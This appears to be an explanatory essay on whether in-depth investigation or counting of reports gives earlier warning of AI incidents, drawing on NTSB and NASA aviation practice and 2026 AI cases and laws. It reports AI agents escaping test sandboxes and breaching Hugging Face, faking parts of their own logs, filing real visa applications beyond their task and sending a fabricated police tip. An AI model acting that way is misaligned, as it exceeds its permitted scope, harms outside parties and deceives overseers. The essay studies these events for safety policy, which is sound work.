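# Investigating single AI incidents in depth versus counting many: which gives earlier warning?

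## What investigating, counting and early warning mean

AI incident analysis is the study of events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits people had set for it. It borrows most of its methods from older safety fields. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes, reconstructs individual events in full. Aviation and health authorities also collect thousands of short reports, sort them into categories and track the counts. Proponents of another school, Safety-II, want these bodies to study how work usually succeeds as well as how it fails. The question of which method gives earlier warning of something worse became pressing for AI in the summer of 2026, when several of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models disclosed that their systems had got out of test environments and into other organisations'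 computers.

### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits. In 2026 an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. It could not load the copy, so it found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and nobody came to harm, but this still counts as an incident because the model had left its task.

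A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, either because something stopped it or because it had no consequences. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, finds a working password for another company's server. If its run ends just as it is about to log in, that is a near miss.

A precursor is an earlier, milder event that shares a cause with a later serious one. For example, a mechanic might find a hairline crack in a bracket a year before the same type of bracket snaps on another aircraft. The term needs care because people usually apply it afterwards, when hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known) makes precursors easy to find. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May 2026,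 two months before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The May activity may have been a precursor, but only if the two events shared a cause, which the dates alone cannot establish.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as the number of flights or agent runs. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Ten escapes in ten thousand agent runs is the same count as ten escapes in ten million, but the rate is a thousand times higher.

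Deep investigation means exhaustively reconstructing one event, its causes and the conditions that allowed it. After a plane crash, the NTSB examines the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance files, and may also review the airline's training and the regulator's oversight. For an AI agent, the main evidence is the transcript, which records what the agent read, wrote and did in one run. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions when it reconstructed the July break-in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. This evidence comes from the victim's side and cannot show what was happening inside OpenAI.

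Counting means collecting many reports, sorting them and looking for trends or clusters. For example, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. It puts the likely total above 80, because companies disclose only part of what happens. California alleges a similar gap at OpenAI alone, in a lawsuit that no court has yet tested. It says that 27 loss-of-control incidents were reported publicly, while the company admitted more than 80 to investigators. A jump from 27 to 80 in a public database would look like a crisis, even though the only change might be that companies were disclosing more.

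### Three tests of early warning

Early warning here means information that reveals a hazard before serious harm occurs and is specific enough to act on. Investigating single incidents and counting many can both produce much information that warns nobody. The definition implies three tests, for novelty, timing and specificity, and each is harder to apply than it looks.

A hazard is novel if the people responsible had not already recognised it. If engineers have known for years that a valve sticks, the fortieth report of it sticking may help them get the money to replace it, but it is not a warning. Whether a hazard counts as novel also depends on how broadly one describes it. Hugging Face itself remarked that the July attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. So the hazard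 was not new if described as "AI agents may attack companies". It was new if described as a flaw in the one internal service through which OpenAI's test machines fetched software, since nobody had known about the flaw. Any hazard can be described broadly enough to have been foreseen or narrowly enough to be new. The sensible level of detail is probably the one at which a person would have done something differently.

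A signal is early if it comes before serious harm. It can only be early relative to a particular harm, since a crash report comes too late for the people on that aircraft but may come before the next crash. In aviation, a fatal accident is an obvious threshold for serious harm, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident, but a company whose servers have been broken into may reasonably think that serious harm starts well below that.

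The relevant date for early warning is also when someone who could act learned of the event. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by TechRadar, the incident went undetected for 72 days, so it gave no warning during that time.

A signal is specific if somebody could act on it. A regulator who learns that agent incidents are rising has a reason to worry but nothing particular to fix, while an engineer who learns that agents reach the internet through the package-fetching service knows what to close. A trend can be specific if it points to a component, a site or a model version, and an investigation can be vague if it ends in advice to improve the safety culture. A specific signal can also be wrong, and a precise account of the wrong cause leads people to fix the wrong thing.

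### Why it matters that there are so few developers

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. TechRadar counts disclosures from four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. KQED also lists xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers, and cautions that a company that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some. In July 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed a containment failure. By October Google and Meta had also disclosed one.

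There are so few frontier developers that they produce few reports. Thirty disclosures in four months, divided by company and type of failure, leave only a handful in each category. But with so few firms to visit, one investigative team could get to know every frontier developer in a year, whereas no health authority could send a team to every hospital after every medication error.

The third peculiarity complicates both methods. Frontier models change every few months, so reports from spring and autumn may describe different systems. By the time an investigator explains one model's behaviour, its successor may be in use. Incidents also often involve unfinished systems, and a model in training differs from one saved copy to the next. The July attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

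### What developers must report, and who must investigate

Reporting an incident and investigating why it happened are separate duties, and a law can impose the first without the second. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body.

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

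- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined above, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

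Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The report can be very short. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Office must review the reports developers send in, but the statute does not require it to investigate. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year, so California's law provides for counting in the sense used above.

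The count of incidents reported under SB 53 did not include the law's first prominent case, the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

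It is less clear which part of the threshold the breach failed to meet. KQED attributes the outcome partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, which OpenAI was running at the time. But the statute's exclusion applies only to the deception trigger, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. Since the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, there is at least an argument that the deception trigger applied. The state could still answer that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and that may well be the better reading.

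In either case, California's first annual summary does not have to include the best-known AI incident of 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A zero in the summary could therefore mean that no incident happened, none crossed the threshold, or someone failed to report one.

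California looked into the breach through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who announced an investigation and on November 16 sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A lawsuit can bring facts to light, but its purpose is to establish liability, which the NTSB leaves to others.

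New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it would require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. By that description, it is a reporting law like California's, but with a shorter deadline. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but a general audit differs from investigating why one event happened.

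The European Union goes somewhat further. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice adds a root-cause analysis, which the developer carries out itself. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the EU rules require neither an independent external investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons between developers.

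None of these reporting rules provides for an independent investigation inside a developer after an incident. The outside researchers who examined the July breach had access because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine whether the company had responded appropriately to what it knew.

The fullest official description of an investigation is in a document of ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on October 16, 2026, for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI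 Incident Response Practices*. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident, though the danger of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Neither definition requires harm to outsiders. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, but they seem to meet none of California's four triggers.

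"Uninstructed" excludes what an agent does after prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The agencies treat those actions as instructed, so a tally of control incidents would leave out hijacked agents, however much damage they did.

After an incident, according to the lawyers' summary in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the developer should:

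- preserve the model's weights, intermediate saved copies and test environment, with tamper-resistant logs good enough to reconstruct what the agent did and its reasoning;
- have humans verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family;
- find out whether similar agents took part or whether the same controls failed elsewhere;
- replay the incident against the strengthened controls before restarting, and write an after-action report.

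The developer investigates itself, although the agencies also recommend independent auditors. After meeting its legal duties, it may share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The same lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, which could give the practices some force in court.

As of mid-November 2026, no federal statute required frontier developers in general to report incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a defence official in charge of designing a way to do so. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, would set a 72-hour deadline and displace the state reporting laws. A Senate bill would set the same deadline for large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's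 *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On November 18, California published recommendations for further state legislation and still described a "gap" in federal oversight, according to Varona (2026), *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

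## The case for investigating single incidents exhaustively

The case for investigating a single AI incident in depth rests mainly on air-crash investigation. Airliners rarely crash, so investigators cannot wait for a large sample, and they have sometimes found in a single wreck a defect that thousands of uneventful flights had not revealed. People who want something similar for AI usually have the NTSB in mind. Its rules on who sees the evidence and who writes the conclusions matter as much as its thoroughness.

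### How the NTSB takes an accident apart

After a major accident, the NTSB sends its Go Team, a group of specialists who take turns on call. According to the NTSB, a senior investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each specialist covers one subject, such as the engines, the airframe, the weather or the crew's activities in the days before the flight. The team usually spends four to ten days at the site and meets every evening to compare progress, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), a guide for companies involved in an accident.

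The first job is to preserve the evidence. Federal rules require the operator to keep the wreckage, recorders and maintenance records intact until the NTSB takes custody of them. Without a recording, even a careful investigation may stall. In October 2024 a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, after its driver passed a double-red signal and went 26 mph over the speed limit. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that investigators could not determine why the driver did so, because the car had no image recorder. The transit authority has since begun installing them. Investigators of an AI incident would face the same problem if the developer had kept no transcripts.

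The specialists lead working groups staffed largely by people from outside organizations, which the NTSB calls parties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others, typically the airline, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the unions. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The NTSB's *The Party System* limits participation to people with useful technical expertise and excludes anyone in a legal or litigation role. *Parties to the investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds that a party should, where practicable, send people who were not directly involved in the accident.

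Each group writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy. NTSB staff then analyse the facts and draft the conclusions without the parties. The parties may submit their own proposed findings, which go into a public docket with the factual reports, so anyone can compare the evidence with the NTSB's conclusions. Staff directors approve most reports, and the agency's five-seat Board votes on the major ones in public. The report states a "probable cause" and often lists contributing factors. US law bars litigants from using the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so the parties have somewhat less reason to fight over its wording.

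The NTSB has no regulatory power, so it then sends non-binding recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators and keeps urging them to act. By its own count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, which is a high rate for voluntary measures. The figure measures compliance rather than lives saved, and it excludes the 1,143 recommendations still open in September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

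The NTSB is the institution best known for exhaustive investigation, but it can investigate only a few of its cases that way. It had 416 staff in September 2025, and each year it takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases and assists with about 450 foreign ones. In 2025 it issued 1,436 reports, of which the Board itself adopted 18. Six of the 1,357 aviation reports produced all 39 of the year's new aviation recommendations. The agency also left more than 200 rail accidents uninvestigated, citing limited resources. Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, a rate of about 90 a year, so an AI board of the same size would also have to choose its cases.

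### Depending on the firm under investigation

The party system exists because the people who understand a particular valve mostly work for the company that built it. That company may also face lawsuits over the accident, and it knows which documents exist while the investigators do not.

Investigators can lack relevant evidence held by a company that is helping them, as happened after the crash of TWA flight 800. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, and the NTSB traced the explosion to fuel vapour in the centre tank. Boeing was a party to the investigation and the NTSB's main technical partner. In 1980, Boeing had studied overheating around the same tank in the military version of the 747 for the US Air Force, but the NTSB did not receive that study until 1999. Boeing said that its staff on the TWA investigation had not known of it.

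By then the NTSB had commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to review how the agency worked. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), concluded that the parties supplied knowledge the NTSB could not get elsewhere, but warned that their conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of an investigation. It recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts from universities, NASA and government laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the party system. I think any AI version would face the same trade-off, since outsiders cannot reconstruct a training run without the developer's help.

 

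In aviation investigations, the parties' opposing interests are a partial safeguard. A manufacturer would rather blame the pilots, and the pilots' union would rather blame the aircraft, so each has a reason to catch what the other leaves out. A frontier AI developer often builds the model, runs it and owns the test environment, so no rival party has comparable knowledge.

### Learning from a sample of one

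One crash is not enough to estimate a crash rate. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on how organisations learn from rare events, distinguishes between using such an event to estimate a probability and trying to make sense of it as something unique. This is much the same as the distinction between counting incidents and investigating them.

The classic argument for investigating single incidents in depth comes from *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), in which the organisation theorists March, Sproull and Tamuz asked how organisations can learn when they have experienced few events. They answered that an organisation can learn more from each event, and described several ways to do so.

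One way to learn more from a single incident is to observe more aspects of what happened. An accident is a single data point only if nothing is recorded except that it occurred. In January 2024 Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, lost a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Four bolts were missing, which the NTSB traced to work at Boeing's factory, where staff had opened the plug without making the required record. The NTSB also found problems unrelated to why the panel came off: crews lacked hands-on training with their oxygen equipment, the cockpit voice recording had been lost, and sudden depressurisation could injure infants on laps. Although nobody died in the accident, the investigation produced 19 new recommendations.

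Investigators can also consider more interpretations of the same incident. They might attribute the missing bolts to a mechanic's lapse, confusing instructions, the loss of experienced workers, or a failure of FAA oversight. Each interpretation suggests a different remedy, and March and colleagues saw value in having people with different interests look at the same history.

An organisation can also learn from events that did not happen. March and colleagues used the term "near-history" for an event that almost happened, and "hypothetical history" for a plausible course of events that someone constructs from what they know. The reasoning is partly that what happened is one draw from the many outcomes that could have followed from the same conditions. If a certain failure kills someone one time in ten, an organisation that learns only from deaths will go through ten failures on average to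 get its first lesson, while one that studies harmless failures can learn from the first.

However, near-histories are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, one manager may conclude that the airspace is dangerous and another that the pilots are good at avoiding collisions. Hypothetical histories are even less constrained, since a determined analyst can construct one to support almost any conclusion. March and colleagues also distinguished reliable learning, in which people come to share an interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation is right. An organisation can easily have the first without the second, and March and colleagues concede that their methods guarantee neither. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* argues that people tend to meet rare events with wishful thinking and prior beliefs, and that they seldom learn from them effectively, although active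 efforts can help.

A good finding from one case at least tells people where to look next. In January 2024 gas from a leaking coupling destroyed a house in Jackson, Mississippi, and killed one person. Three days later another leaking coupling caused an explosion less than a mile away. Over the following 15 months the gas company identified 2,206 underground leaks within the city limits, and reported repairing them all.

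### Looking past the root cause

Many investigations aim to find a root cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that investigators usually stop at an arbitrary point, because they follow a chain of events backwards until they reach something familiar or someone to blame. Her alternative, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats accidents as failures of control, in which the people, rules and equipment meant to keep a system within safe limits did not do so. On this view, an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

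Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts, which are easier to follow with the door plug as an example:

1. The analyst defines the loss, the hazard (an aircraft leaving the factory with an unsecured panel) and the safety requirement that somebody or something should have enforced.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, showing who controls whom and what feedback comes back. Here the FAA oversees Boeing, managers oversee the production line, and written procedures guide the mechanics.
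3. For each level, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense to the people there at the time.
4. The analyst looks for problems that cut across levels, such as poor communication or the gradual loss of experienced staff.
5. The analyst recommends changes to the whole structure and assigns someone to check whether they work.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the flight 1282 accident as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and named ineffective FAA surveillance as a contributing factor. But naming a probable cause ranks the factors, and Leveson thinks that ranking encourages people to fix the top one and neglect the others.

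A drawback of CAST's breadth is that an analyst who looks for communication problems will find them in almost any organisation, whether or not they made a difference to the accident. A similar objection applies to investigation methods more widely. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined a set of accident investigation manuals, found that each one embodied assumptions about how accidents happen, and argued that the causes investigators report reflect those assumptions. CAST replaces one set of assumptions with another, arguably better, set. Whatever the method, the best protection is probably to test a proposed cause physically or against other cases.

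Hindsight bias is harder to remove because investigators always know the outcome. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them which outcome had occurred. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced their answers.

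Knowing the outcome also changes how harshly experts judge. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a series of cases, and varied only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of appropriate care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Leveson recommends reconstructing what people knew at each moment and avoiding phrases such as "failed to" and "should have". This probably reduces blame, but it does less to stop people from treating an ambiguous sign as an obvious precursor once the disaster has happened.

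### The Boeing 737 rudder

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right and dived into a park as it approached Colorado Springs. All 25 people aboard died. The NTSB investigated the crash for 21 months but could not establish the cause. The main candidates in its report were a fault in the flight controls and a violent swirl of wind off the mountains. The flight recorder was an old type that logged only five kinds of data, which did not include the rudder's position.

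Investigators had a clue from another United 737, whose rudder pedal jammed in July 1992 while the captain was checking the controls on the ground in Chicago. Tests showed that a valve in that aircraft's rudder unit could, under some conditions, send the rudder the wrong way. The valve directs hydraulic fluid to push the rudder left or right, and has two slides, one inside the other, so that one can compensate if the other jams. The NTSB warned the FAA about the valve in November 1992, and the FAA ordered recurring tests in early 1994. But the investigators found no proof that the Colorado Springs valve had malfunctioned in this way.

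On September 8, 1994, USAir flight 427, also a 737, flew into the wake of another airliner near Pittsburgh, rolled left and crashed, killing all 132 people aboard. Investigators worked out from the aircraft's motion that the rudder had probably swung fully to the left, but they could not tell whether the valve or a pilot had moved it there. Boeing argued that a startled crew might have pressed the wrong pedal and held it, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system.

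In the next case, on June 9, 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 suddenly rolled right on its way into Richmond, Virginia. The captain pushed the opposite rudder pedal, which felt stiff, regained control and landed with all 53 people alive. Investigators could now interview the crew, test an intact aircraft and explain why this crew had survived. Flight 517 was flying at about 250 knots, fast enough for the ailerons (the wing surfaces that bank an aircraft) to overcome a fully deflected rudder. USAir 427 had been flying at about 190 knots, where the ailerons could barely do so.

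That autumn, investigators chilled the valve from the USAir aircraft and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, and the outer slide jammed. A Boeing engineer studying the test data then noticed that when the outer slide was stuck, the inner one could travel too far and open the wrong passages. The rudder would then move opposite to the pedal, so a pilot who pushed harder to correct the turn would make it worse.

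In March 1999, four and a half years after the USAir crash, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had "most likely" reversed. It could not be certain because the valve bore no mark of a jam and the laboratory conditions were harsher than those of a normal flight. The argument relied heavily on comparing the three cases. Wind off the mountains could explain Colorado Springs but not Richmond. A pilot's mistake could explain Pittsburgh, but the Eastwind captain survived and could say which pedal he had pressed. Rudder reversal could explain all three, and in 2001 the NTSB revised its report on United 585 accordingly.

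The harmless jam in Chicago led the NTSB to warn about the valve nearly two years before the second crash, but the warning did not prevent that crash. The exhaustive investigation of the first crash had narrowed the possibilities and preserved evidence that proved valuable later, but investigators could not choose between the explanations until they had other cases to compare. This does not favor counting either, because three events are too few to show a trend, and a tally of 737s that had rolled unexpectedly would not have led anyone to chill a valve. The successful method was to compare a few closely investigated cases, including one in which nobody died. It also depended on Boeing, which both disputed the rudder explanation and employed the engineer who found the mechanism.

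### Waiting for the report

The NTSB generally tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to its publication *The Investigative Process*, and hard cases take longer. Investigators can warn people before then. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days, although it normally gives facts without a cause. When the NTSB believes that a similar accident could soon kill people, it issues an urgent recommendation without waiting for the final report. It issued 14 of these in 2025, including two within about five weeks of the midair collision over Washington that January.

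Investigators can prompt safety action before they finish an investigation. In February 2025 a Learjet veered off the runway at Scottsdale, Arizona, and hit a parked aircraft, killing the Learjet's captain. The NTSB found that mechanics could assemble a pin in the landing gear wrongly and routine inspections wouldn't reveal it. In October, with the investigation still open, it published that finding and an urgent recommendation to the FAA. The rudder investigators also prompted early action. In 1996 and 1997, about two years before their final report, the FAA ordered checks and then the installation of redesigned valves.

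Interim warnings like these help only if investigators have found something specific and somebody acts on the warning. The FAA took more than a year to order tests after the NTSB's 1992 warning about the rudder valve. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2019 before investigators had finished their inquiry into the first crash. Delay would be a bigger problem in frontier AI, where a report that took two years would mostly describe models that developers had already replaced. Its findings about test environments, monitoring and company procedures might still apply, because those tend to outlast any one model.

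## The case for counting reports and watching trends

An investigator needs an event that stands out, and some hazards never produce one. Suppose a company uses an AI model to screen job applicants, and the model rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. Each rejection has a plausible explanation, such as a gap in employment or a missing certificate, so even a thorough investigation of one would probably find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when somebody compares several thousand decisions. Drug side effects are often hard to detect from a single case too. Older people have heart attacks whether or not they take a new painkiller, so a doctor who sees one patient have a heart attack while taking it cannot tell whether the drug contributed.

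A small staff can also process reports quickly. NASA runs a reporting system for pilots, and at one point about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, according to InvestigateWest. An NTSB investigation usually takes one to two years. The three-day reviews are much shallower, but they cover far more events.

Counts can also correct the impression that a few vivid events leave. In 2026 James Fallows argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that the foundations of American air safety might be cracking, citing the midair collision over Washington that killed 67 people and several later accidents. The NTSB objected publicly, and Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* compared his argument with the figures. US civil aviation had about 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, down from 6.6 in 2010. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle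 or person is on a runway without permission, had fallen from 33 per million takeoffs and landings in 2023 to 26 so far in 2026. Someone who followed only the news would probably have guessed that both rates were rising.

These figures do not quite refute Fallows, who accepted that flying was still extremely safe by every statistical measure. Most of the accidents in the NTSB's total involve small private aircraft, so the overall rate would barely change if airline flying became somewhat more dangerous.

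### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia while descending towards Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard (Werfelman, 2024). The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and gone down to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude applied. According to NASA, the NTSB also found that the approach chart showed the altitude restrictions poorly.

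Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. After landing, they realised what had happened and reported it to United's new internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots. But airlines had no system for sharing such warnings, so this one never reached TWA's crews.

Aviation incident reporting traces its origins to the crash of TWA Flight 514. One report would have been enough warning if the right people had read it, so the case isn't really an argument for statistics. It does support collecting every report, because then nobody needs to know beforehand which one will matter.

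The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in aviation can report to it.

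NASA promises to keep reporters' identities confidential, and the FAA offers them two kinds of protection. The FAA will not use the reports as evidence in enforcement cases. It also waives the penalty for a violation, even if it learns of the violation from another source, under conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent.
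- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still record that a violation took place, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, thought a reporting system could conceivably work without the waiver of penalties, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement. He directed ASRS, which gave him reason to think well of it but also long experience of what made people willing to report. More than 70% of the reports included human errors, often the reporter's own.

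ASRS reports are confidential, except that staff must send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached. The FAA is still adjusting the incentives for sharing other safety information. In October 2026, it issued an order protecting certain information that industry groups share voluntarily, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

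Reynard argued that incident reports provide evidence that is hard to get from accidents. Accidents are rare, the pilots have often died, and those who survive may face lawsuits that discourage them from admitting an error. Incidents happen much more often, and the people involved are alive and usually face no liability, so an analyst can telephone them and ask why they did what they did.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI that borrows from ASRS. It suggested that the hub be run by NIST, which has no enforcement powers, at an estimated cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can delete an airline's name because many airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports. There are only a few frontier developers, so a description of the test environment might be enough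 to identify the company.

### From a report to an alert

Two ASRS analysts, typically retired or experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They sort it by type, combine it with any other reports of the same event, and decide whether it needs fuller analysis. If it does, an analyst may call the reporter to clarify details. The analyst then codes the event under standard headings, including what stopped it from becoming an accident. Staff remove the names and destroy the original. About 7% of reports end up in the public database, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

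When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA can alert the organization responsible. It uses an Alert Bulletin for urgent matters and a For Your Information Notice for the rest. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In 2023 one alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another concerned two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land, and the FAA arranged a correction.

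Alerts like these are specific and arrive in days or weeks. They also depend on somebody reading closely, often just a single report, so they rely as much on expert judgment as on counting. Counting becomes more important when no report looks serious alone. Reynard wrote that his staff had often thought a report trivial until later ones pointed to the same underlying problem, and that they had stopped trying to say which reports were trivial.

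NASA credits ASRS with helping to bring about the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity and conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. ASRS analysts do not check a reporter's account with other people. ASRS has no resources to investigate, so it relies on whoever receives an alert to do so.

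### What two million reports can show

The number of reports ASRS receives is not a measure of how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days in the 1970s and now generally receives more than 10,000, but nobody believes flying has become 25 times as dangerous. Reports have increased partly because airlines now pass them on electronically from their own safety programmes and because people trust the system more than they did at first. The total passed 2.3 million by April 2026. The annual number fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

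*ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a paper from the programme itself, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, "although they are sometimes treated as such". The FAA generally advises against using ASRS data to work out distributions or trends, because many events go unreported and NASA does not verify the accounts. It says the reports can still be very effective for identifying hazards and precursors.

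People draw trends from the data anyway. AviatorDB's *A House of Cards at 30,000 Feet*, a press release from an aviation data company, used ASRS reports to claim that near midair collisions had risen from 182 a year to 660 while the number of controllers fell. The rise may be real, pilots may have become more willing to report close calls, or NASA's analysts may have selected more of them for the public database. The counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

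It is hard to establish how often something nearly goes wrong, even in aviation, which records every flight. NASA tried to measure the rates directly between 2001 and 2004, when its contractors surveyed 29,000 commercial pilots instead of waiting for voluntary reports, according to SpaceNews. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later found so many deficiencies that they recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. The GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, called the project a successful proof of concept but also said the survey would need changes before anyone revived it.

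### Comparing shares when the number of users is unknown

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They know how many side-effect reports they have received for a drug, but often not how many people took it or how many had a side effect and didn't report it. Disproportionality analysis partly gets around this by comparing reports with other reports.

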